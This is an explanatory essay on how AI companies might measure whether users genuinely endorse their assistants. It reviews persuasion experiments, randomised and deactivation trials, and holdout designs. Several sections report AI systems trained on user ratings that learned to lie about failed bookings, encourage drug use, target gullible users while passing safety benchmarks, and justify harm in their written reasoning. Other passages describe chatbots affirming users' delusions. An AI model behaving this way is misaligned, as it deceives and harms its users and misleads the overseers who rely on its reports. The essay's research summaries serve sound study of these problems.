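Some participants began with a view opposed to the goal of the chatbot or the cards. In the investment experiments, 65% of them switched sides after talking to the chatbot with manipulative tactics, 62% after talking to the chatbot without them, and 35% after reading the cards. For public policy, the figures were 49%, 46% and 31%. For supplements, they were 55%, 41% and 46%, so the chatbot without the tactics did no better than the cards.

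The tactics seem to have added little in the first two subjects. In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot, yet the two changed people's views about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, if anything. Ordinary one-sided argument may have caused most of the change, in which case a company can't remove its assistant's influence just by training it not to flatter or frighten people.

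Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on several statements. These are the averages:

| Subject | Chatbot's instructions | It was helpful | It was balanced and objective | Its main priority was my best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Hidden goal only | 4.25 | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Public policy | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 4.24 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
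| Investment | Hidden goal only | 3.90 | 3.56 | 3.80 |
| Investment | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 4.06 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| Supplements | Hidden goal only | 2.71 | 2.48 | 2.73 |
| Supplements | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics | 3.16 | 2.64 | 2.99 |

The chatbot changed the most minds on investments. People in those conversations tended to agree that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, although it had been instructed to push them towards a particular fund. Adding manipulative tactics made it seem slightly less balanced on policy and investments, but no less helpful. On supplements, people liked the manipulative version better.

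A satisfaction survey would therefore not have identified the chatbot using these tactics. But both versions had a hidden goal, and nobody rated a neutral chatbot, which might have scored higher than both. The experiments also measured satisfaction with one conversation rather than endorsement.

The second step of the argument requires users' opinions of the assistant to change. The most relevant evidence is Shi and colleagues' month-long study, in which personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to take personal issues to an AI. An assistant can also raise its ratings without mentioning itself. If it persuades someone that their friends are plotting against them, its advice to avoid those friends will seem excellent to that person. This is consistent with the high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs. *Position* describes reports of people in delusional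 spirals who told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation, and relatives who read the exchanges said that the person had come to treat ordinary supportive language as evidence for it.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on user ratings to see how far it would go in influencing the users. Language models played the users in all the conversations and gave all the ratings. Nobody has publicly run this kind of experiment with real people.

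They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. They used four kinds of conversation:

| What the simulated user wanted | What tended to raise the rating | What the model learned to do |
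|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encouragement | Encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| A booking, through a tool that failed | Not hearing about the failure | Say that the booking had worked, or discourage the user from making it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
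| A view on a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's opinion |

The original model gave almost no harmful replies in the first two settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters, showed the same pattern.

The model influenced users' answers, in the sense used here, in only two of the four settings. When it encouraged a drug habit or an extreme opinion, it gave users something they already rewarded. In the booking conversations, it gave users a false belief. In the advice conversations, it changed what users did, which changed how they felt and then how they rated the model. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice.

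Not everyone would thank a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers also repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Some rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded good advice, and their descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else properly. The result held when the descriptions differed in ways that didn't mention gullibility.

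This would be hard to detect in a survey average. If the assistant turned 2% of users from a no to a yes, the endorsement rate would rise by 2 points, which is less than the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people. Standard tests would not have caught it either, since the models trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

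They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove any that looked harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter missed. In the booking conversations, it stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead asked questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never suspect a remark like this, whereas they would eventually discover that a ticket was missing.

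The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although training had never rewarded the written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but a company that read its assistant's reasoning to check for manipulation could be wrongly reassured.

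These experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users behave that way. Williams and colleagues say a trial with real people would have been very costly and possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human evaluators' feedback taught models to convince those evaluators that wrong answers were right.

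*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a later theoretical paper, analyses part of the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. If people more often prefer replies that accept their premises, the system that predicts their preferences can learn to score agreement highly, and training then amplifies it. The paper proposes staying as close as possible to the normal training result while forbidding any increase in sycophancy over the starting model. That could work for a fault as easy to define as agreeing with false statements, but a rule against the remark about the weather in New York would be much harder to write.

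### A reward that the assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses the problem mathematically. In the usual model of training, an AI takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed rule scores the action. The AI learns to get the highest total score. In the paper's model, the score depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

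In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would initially score being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at +100. If the AI does nothing, the score is 0 and Bob returns to his original state.

The total is −100 with one showing, 0 with two, +100 with three, and +800 with ten. Any system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen and looks at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. A system that asks Bob at the end to judge everything that happened does best by converting him even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob approves. A survey that asks long-standing users to judge their past use works the same way.

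A short time horizon doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait is the best choice for a system that looks only one step ahead, but not for one that looks further, because users come to distrust the recommendations. Waiting before asking users for their opinion therefore helps with influence that people come to resent, but it also allows more time for the kind that changed Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a change of mind is permanent. If the best average score available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

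We can't tell from the mathematics whether the change was bad. We could replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons. A boy hates his first lesson (−100), but the lessons make him love music, and he enjoys every later one (+100). The numbers are all the same, but most people would say that his teacher had done well.

### Which changes of mind should count

A student who has learned statistics from an AI tutor may endorse the tutor because of what it taught them. It would be a mistake to treat that influence as bias and remove it from the measurement. An endorsement figure should therefore include some of the assistant's influence on its users, but it is hard to decide which kinds.

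Akbulut and colleagues distinguish between rational persuasion, which is open about its aim and offers evidence the person can examine, and manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning. The tutor clearly uses rational persuasion, while the chatbot that lied about bookings is manipulative. An assistant that mentions only true facts, all favouring one side, is harder to classify. Another approach is to let the user decide, but this requires choosing when to ask them and what to tell them first.

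One option is to judge the assistant by the user's original opinions, which the assistant can't have produced. The original Bob would have refused the conspiracy theories. But a student who thinks statistics is a waste of time would also have refused the tutor, and the earlier self can approve of something that turns out badly. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he hates it. By his earlier self's standards, the assistant should keep encouraging him.

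**Asking the informed later self** is closest to reflective endorsement, and it gives the right answer about the statistics student. It should also expose many false beliefs, since an informed user would know that there was no plot. It fails when the assistant has changed what someone cares about. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant was trained for her future satisfaction and has learned that calming her worries works better than nagging, so it calms them, and she ends up happily eating burgers. If she knows all the health risks and no longer minds them, more information won't change her answer, even though her earlier self would be appalled.

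**Surveying users after a month away from the assistant** would reveal any influence that needs constant renewal. It would work for Bob, who recovers as soon as the AI stops, but not for the user from an earlier section who ended a friendship over an imaginary plot, because that belief could easily survive the month. A break can also remove a good influence. Someone who stays sober with the help of nightly conversations might start drinking again without them, and then say in the survey that the assistant was a nuisance.

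The company could tell users how the assistant changed their minds and ask whether they approve of that process. Alice might object if she learned that her assistant soothed her because soothed users gave higher ratings. But the assistant may also have changed how she judges the process. If it has spent a year teaching a user that any doubt about its advice is just anxiety, that user may approve even after hearing a full description of what it did.

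Carroll and colleagues propose a rule under which an AI may act only if every possible version of the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no AI. But under this rule the student who hates statistics could veto the tutor, and in Bob's case the AI could not act at all. They conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They also point out that people help one another without having settled this question.

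The informed later self, combined with a description of what the assistant did, is probably the best of these standards for an endorsement survey. The other two reject too much teaching and too much useful support, but they are still worth using as warnings. If users endorse the assistant while they have it but stop endorsing it after a month without it, or if they would have been horrified at sign-up by what they now approve of, the company should find out why before counting their answers as endorsement.

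All of this assumes that the company knows its assistant changed someone's mind, but people change their minds for many other reasons over six months. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, but a company can compare large groups if it randomly assigns who goes without the assistant.

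## What randomised trials show that product metrics miss

People who speak to ChatGPT aloud appear to use it far more emotionally than people who type. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024, and most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations. A product team could easily conclude that the voice makes people attached. But when chance decided who got voice and who got text, in a trial with 981 people, the difference disappeared, and on many measures the text conversations were the more emotional ones. The researchers' explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak. (The comparison isn't perfect, because two thirds of the people in the trial had to discuss set topics.)

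Random assignment removes this self-selection. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike at the start, even in traits that nobody measured, such as how much someone wants company. A later difference too big to be luck must come from what the researchers gave each group or from something that went wrong after the assignment.

Participants in randomised trials often drop out or don't do what the researchers asked. Statistical methods can reduce the resulting errors, but they can't do much about who takes part or how long trials last. Most participants are paid volunteers who would accept either assignment, and most trials last a few weeks, while lost skills and neglected friendships may take years to show.

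### Keeping people in the group that chance gave them

Suppose the invented company finds 2,000 people who don't use its assistant and gives it to a random 1,000 of them. A month later it asks everyone whether their life is going well. In the group without the assistant, 500 say yes. In the group given the assistant, 800 people used it, and 480 of them say yes. The other 200 never opened it. Many of them were having a hard month, and only 60 of the 200 say yes.

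Comparing the people who used the assistant with the group that didn't get it leaves 200 struggling people out of the first group but keeps people just like them in the second. If the company makes this comparison, it finds 60% against 50% and credits its product with the 10-point difference.

Analysis by assigned group, which researchers call intention-to-treat analysis, compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did afterwards. Here that is 540 in 1,000 against 500 in 1,000, or 4 points. This is the effect of being given the assistant. The effect on the people who actually used it is:

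effect on those who used it = difference between assigned groups / difference in the share who used it

In the example, that is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points, half of what the company first thought. The formula works if nobody in the other group got the assistant because they had been denied it, and if being given the assistant has no effect on people who never open it.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) analysed a trial of Flourish, an AI wellbeing app, counting all participants however little they used it. Loneliness fell over the semester both among students who had the app and among those who didn't, but it fell faster among those who had it. The trial is good evidence that an AI product designed to improve wellbeing can help people. Without a comparison group, the developer could have credited the app with the whole fall in loneliness, including the part that came from students settling in.

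### When more people drop out of one group

Analysing a trial by assigned group requires an answer from every participant, which trials rarely get. The groups remain comparable if the same kinds of people drop out of both, but not if having the assistant affects who drops out.

Suppose that in a second trial, again with 1,000 people in each group, 90% of the assistant group and 80% of the other group finish. Among the finishers, 540 of 900 with the assistant (60%) and 400 of 800 without it (50%) say their life is going well. The economist David Lee proposed a method for calculating how much drop-out could have distorted such a difference. It assumes that assignment affects drop-out in only one direction, so that anyone who would finish without the assistant would also finish with it. Under this assumption, the 900 finishers in the assistant group consist of 800 people who would have finished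 in either group and 100 who finished only because they had the assistant.

Nobody can tell which 100 those are, so the method removes a ninth of the 900 in the least favourable way and then in the most favourable way:

- If all 100 said yes, 440 of the other 800 did, which is 55%. The assistant's effect is 5 points.
- If all 100 said no, 540 of the other 800 said yes, which is 67.5%. The effect is 17.5 points.

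These two figures are called Lee's bounds. The worst-case bounds from the section on non-response would run from −6 to 24 points here, so Lee's bounds depend heavily on the assumption about direction. That assumption would be false if some people quit because the assistant annoyed them while others quit because they weren't given it. The bounds also apply only to people who would finish in either group, and they don't account for sampling error.

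### Five versions of one chatbot

Drop-out was a minor problem in Kirk and colleagues' four-week British trial. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, and people left all the groups at similar rates.

The researchers used a steering vector to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's internal activity while it writes, in any amount. They used settings of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At −1 the chatbot was formal and distant, at 0 it behaved as normal, and at +1 it joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. A steering vector suits a trial better than written instructions because participants can't talk the chatbot out of its assigned personality. The researchers also randomised whether each person discussed their emotional life or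 British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The friendly versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Appeal peaked at a friendliness of +0.5, and people liked the +1 version less. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical model from 2025 scored about +0.3.

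Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Those using the friendly versions rated their sadness 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Sadness grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendly ones, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People felt less and less understood by the chatbot over the month, but those who had used a friendly version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

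Yet psychological health was nearly the same among people who used the friendly and cold versions. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (margin of error −0.05 to 0.05), and social health differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These margins rule out all but very small average effects over a month.

An average can hide people who fared badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared friendly versions and emotional topics with cold versions and policy debates. But the classification counts only whether each trend went up or down,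 so some of the 23% may hardly have changed.

The more general claim that a month of AI use brought no discernible benefit is weaker, because everyone in the trial used the chatbot. The researchers took their baseline from a second trial, in which 1,506 of the two trials' 3,534 participants had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. People who had discussed policy for a month ended up in slightly better emotional health than those who had one session, while people who had discussed their feelings for a month did not differ from the single-session group.

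At the end, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, though the pay of £12 an hour may have influenced some of their answers. A company would have been pleased with that figure and with participants' growing desire for AI companionship.

### Voice, text and heavy use

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial of voice and text together, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report it in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Shi and colleagues' finding about whom people turn to with personal issues comes from the same 981 participants.

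The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic (personal, impersonal or free choice) and a way of talking to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. Participants typed, spoke to a lively and expressive voice, or spoke to a formal and detached one. Combining the three topics with the three ways of talking made nine groups. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

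The paper contains several kinds of result, and only some of them compare groups that chance created:

| Finding | What the researchers compared | Does it show cause and effect? |
|---|---|---|
| People with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed | Random groups, adjusted for minutes of use | Only in part |
| Personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic | Random groups, adjusted for minutes of use | Only in part |
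| Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and saw less of other people | The same people before and after | No |
| People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of others and were more dependent | Heavy and light users | No |

Because the first two comparisons adjust for minutes of use, they only partly show cause and effect. People assigned the lively voice chose to talk for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 4.4 for people who typed, so the minutes were partly a result of the assignment. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore matches, for example, an unusually keen text user with a more ordinary voice user at ten minutes a day. Random assignment was meant to prevent such mismatches. The differences were also small. Loneliness differed by about 0.04 between voice and text, on a scale from 1 to 4.

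The researchers also excluded anyone who didn't stick to their assigned way of talking or who missed too many tasks or surveys. The analysis leaves out more than half of those who enrolled, so it doesn't compare the full groups as they were randomised.

The last row of the table got the most attention. It suggests that heavy use may make people lonely, but the trial didn't test this properly because it didn't assign people to heavy use. Phang and colleagues report that people who saw less of others at the start went on to use the chatbot more, although this link was weak. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad break-up in the second week could still cause both long conversations and loneliness. Most people in this trial did little more than the required five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the results provide little evidence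 about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the general fall in loneliness, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues say they would add such a group if they ran the trial again.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing Wordle and other New York Times word games. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week.

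After three weeks, the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company and support in the first and second weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after one week), but this difference had disappeared by the end. It isn't clear whether such a wish is good or bad, because it could lead someone to ring a friend, or it could be a need that the chatbot had stirred up and left unmet.

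The analysis includes only the 155 people who finished, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, and few things change people's loneliness that much in three weeks. So the trial makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one in either direction.

The finding that matters most for endorsement is that participants who saw Replika as more human, conscious or capable of feeling were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends. By the last day, the correlation was 0.71. But their scores on an 18-item scale of social health showed no such link. Either the scale missed a real improvement, or people who saw the chatbot as more human credited it with benefits it hadn't brought. Part of the link may only reflect how some people answer surveys, because after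 one week there was also a weaker correlation (0.35) between attributing a mind to word games and saying they had helped relationships.

### Taking the assistant away

As more people use AI, trials that introduce it to newcomers get harder to run and describe fewer people. A deactivation trial instead pays existing users to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one run between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked the list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which also showed use on other devices.

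The participants mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Even so, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. People also saw others in person more often (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). They didn't work longer hours. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Mood and wider psychological wellbeing didn't change significantly.

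Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They also said they were using AI much less. But in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared, the groups did not differ significantly, so self-reports need checking even in a trial.

A satisfaction survey could not have found the effect on loneliness, because a user who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT has no reason to think about the phone call they would otherwise have made to their mother.

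The effect is small, though, and drop-out could account for it. In the two-week group 85.9% finished, against 74.3% in the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. To bound the effect, Lee's method would remove 13.5% of the finishers in the two-week group, or about 36 people. Removing that share from one end of a bell curve moves the average by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the measured effect. Using each person's change since the start would shrink this shift, perhaps by half, but the bounds would probably still include zero. Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted for drop-out by using the answers people gave before leaving and by giving more weight to finishers who resembled the leavers. Their results barely changed, which is reassuring if the traits they measured explain who left.

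Among participants who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully followed the rules. The main analysis kept the rule-breakers in their assigned groups, which would normally make the estimated effect smaller than the effect of abstaining completely.

The trial included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who depended on an assistant for their job, or couldn't bear to part with an AI companion, would have refused, so the results describe people who could easily do without AI.

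### Programmers who thought they were faster

The clearest case of users misjudging an AI tool comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

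The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and is now out of date, but the error in perception is still instructive. Experts judging their own work just after doing it got the direction of the effect wrong. They knew how long each task had taken, but not how long the same task would have taken the other way. Users who say whether an assistant is good for them face the same difficulty, since they have to compare their life with what it would have been without the assistant.

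METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that programmers' attachment to AI undermined the study. More people refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The first study had paid $150, so the lower rate probably put some people off too. One original participant, torn about returning, said, "I really like using AI!" Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

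Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, even a perfectly randomised trial of the other seven will show no saving. Lee's bounds can't correct for this, because the three tasks were left out before randomisation.

METR now estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers, with a margin of error from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence about how much larger. In addition, one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a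 task had taken.

People who turn down money to keep a tool surely value it, but their refusals can't show whether they are right about the benefits, mistaken or hooked. The first group of programmers valued their tools too, while the tools were slowing them down, and the Reddit writer who talked to bots all night also found it hard to stop.

### What trials add to a company's own figures

AI companies already run many randomised trials, because every A/B test is one. OpenAI's test of the April 2025 update was randomised, and it correctly found that users preferred the new version. The trials in this section differ from it mainly in what they measured and for how long, and some also included a comparison group that did not use the AI.

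| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Which replies please the people who click | What happened after the user acted on the reply |
| Retention | Who keeps using the product | Whether staying is good for them |
| Satisfaction survey | How the people who answer rate the product | How their lives would be going without it |
| A/B test of any of these | Whether a change to the product moved the score | Whether users are better off |
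| Trial that compares versions on wellbeing | Whether one version is better for people than another | Whether people would be better off with neither |
| Trial with a group that goes without | Whether having the assistant changes loneliness, mood or work | Effects on people who refuse to take part, or after the trial ends |

Trials and product metrics can lead to opposite conclusions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that followed a representative American sample for three weeks. Most people preferred a sycophantic AI to other response styles because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. But over three weeks, people who talked to a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions,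 and nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. An A/B test that counted preferences would have favoured the sycophantic version, and no score given to the chatbot would have measured the decline in people's satisfaction with their other interactions.

Product metrics are cheap to collect, cover people using the assistant as they normally do, and include the rare heavy users, of whom a trial of 1,000 people may contain only a handful. Phang and colleagues needed both product data and a trial to discover that emotional users choose voice.

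A randomised trial is also not necessarily independent. A company can run a sound one and then publish only the outcomes it likes. Four of the eleven researchers on the voice and text trial worked at OpenAI, though the team registered its main questions in advance, which makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome result unnoticed. Independent researchers, however, can end up with a badly skewed sample. Zhang and colleagues recruited Character.AI users without the company's help, but most of the participants dropped out within a year, and participants chose for themselves how much to chat. Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford University and the British government's AI Security Institute, had both independence and random assignment.

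### What developers can say in reply

A developer whose product does badly in a trial can object, usually correctly, that the trial tested an old model. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the leading ones of its day, and METR's estimates moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up within a year. An old trial is a poor guide to the size of an effect today, but the effect could now be more helpful or more harmful, since a better model may also be better at winning people over. Only developers can solve this problem, by running trials on models before releasing them.

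Developers can also object to assigned tasks, since someone told to discuss their most treasured memory with ChatGPT isn't using it as they would at home. Phang and colleagues accept this about their own trial. They expect that it made emotional use look weaker than it is, because people usually seek out such conversations themselves. So this objection doesn't always favour the developer. It also doesn't apply to Guingrich and Graziano's trial, where participants could talk to Replika about anything.

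Many trial participants never wanted the product, and Shi and colleagues found that people who choose an AI get more out of it. An average over all participants could hide a benefit or harm to the people who would sign up. Deactivation trials largely avoid this problem because they start with people who chose the assistant and have used it for at least a month, but they lose the people who won't give it up.

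The objection that wellbeing scales leave out much of what people value is harder to answer. A user may be as lonely as before but glad to have understood a medical letter, finished a novel or stopped dreading their tax return. Someone may also prefer asking ChatGPT to bothering a colleague, even if it means slightly less company. None of the trials above asked participants whether, all things considered, their use of AI was good for them, so none measured endorsement.

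A deactivation trial could easily test whether users' endorsement of an assistant depends on not having gone without it. One group would keep the assistant and the other would go without it for two weeks. The researchers would then ask both groups whether they endorsed their use of it in the three months before the trial. If 70% of the people who kept the assistant endorsed that use and only 55% of the others did, 15 percentage points of the first group's endorsement would depend on not having gone without it.

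## Holdout groups and held-out surveys

Holdout groups and held-out surveys guard against different errors. A holdout group is a set of people, chosen at random, who don't get a product, feature or change. Most trials last a few weeks, but a company can keep a comparison going for years because it decides who gets its product and each new feature. A held-out survey is one whose answers the company sets aside and never uses to train, tune or select the system, so that nobody uses them to raise the score.

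| Source of error | Holdout group | Held-out survey |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose the product differ from people who didn't | Removes it | Leaves it |
| The season or the news shifted everyone's answers | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Unhappy users have left | Removes it only if the company also surveys the leavers | Leaves it, unless the company also surveys the leavers |
| Contented people answer more often | Removes it only if it is equally strong in both groups | Leaves it |
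| The company trained on the answers or picked the version that scored best | Leaves it | Removes it |
| The assistant changed how users judge it | Leaves it, if the question is about the assistant | Leaves it |

### What years of withholding have shown

Google's search advertising team used long experiments to find an effect that short ones miss. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that running an ordinary test for longer wasn't enough, because the lasting change in users was much smaller than the immediate effect of the extra ads, which kept drifting with the season and with other updates. So after a treatment that typically lasted about three months, the team showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference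 in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier.

The Google team also tracked the change as it happened. Each day they gave the new treatment to a fresh random set of users who normally saw the standard ads, and compared them with users who had been getting it for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so they differed only in the ads they had seen before. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut its mobile ad load by about half over two years, which the team says benefited both users and the business.

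Pandora, an American music service, varied the number of audio ads for almost 35 million listeners and kept each person at the same level for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

A longer test can reverse the result. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality rules, including the ones against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes this case in its report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, for example, the decision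 after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

That is reassuring for a company that wants to predict engagement from engagement, though two months isn't very long. It doesn't show whether engagement predicts endorsement. Workshop participants also thought that reversals were more likely after changes to the quality of content, and an update that makes an assistant more flattering is such a change.

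Facebook has a holdout that comes closer to measuring what users value. Since 2013 it has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to see almost no ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads and offered each of them money to give up Facebook for a month. Some of the offers were real. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but their median price for giving it up was $31.04, nearly the same as the $31.95 for people without ads. A product team measuring only time spent would have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably less valuable to its users.

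However, the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past 30 days. Pandora's experiment found that more ads made people less likely to be listening at all by the end. If ads also drove some people off Facebook, the people who minded ads most were missing from the group with ads, and the comparison made ads look less harmful than they are. Random assignment doesn't prevent this survivorship bias if the company surveys only those who stayed.

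### What to ask people who don't have the assistant

Someone who has never used an assistant can't say whether they endorse using it. A company with a holdout group therefore has to ask that group a different question or withhold something other than the assistant itself.

It could ask both groups the same questions about their lives, such as how lonely they are or whether their work is going well, as the deactivation trials did. A holdout that starts at sign-up could run for much longer, which may matter. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. Account age wasn't randomly assigned, so this only hints that the effects build up over time. But answers about people's lives don't measure endorsement.

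A holdout can withhold one feature or version instead of the whole assistant, so that everyone still uses some form of the assistant and can answer the endorsement question. If 56% of users with a memory feature endorse their use and 50% of users without it do, the feature added 6 points to stated endorsement. But this comparison can't show whether people would be better off with no assistant, or detect any influence that both versions share.

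A company could also ask people about their past use after a period away. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar study of Facebook users in 2018. The researchers paid a random group $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, while a control group went without Facebook for only 24 hours, so both groups had some experience of being without it. Only 24 of the 1,661 participants missed the final survey.

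About 80% of the people who had left for four weeks agreed that the break had been good for them. They also asked for up to 14% less money than the control group to stay away another four weeks, so the break changed how they valued the product. But they still wanted a lot of money to leave again, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of them calling the break good. Allcott and colleagues don't claim to know which measure deserves more weight. The trial also excluded the 39% of people who had wanted $102 or more to leave, who were probably the most attached.

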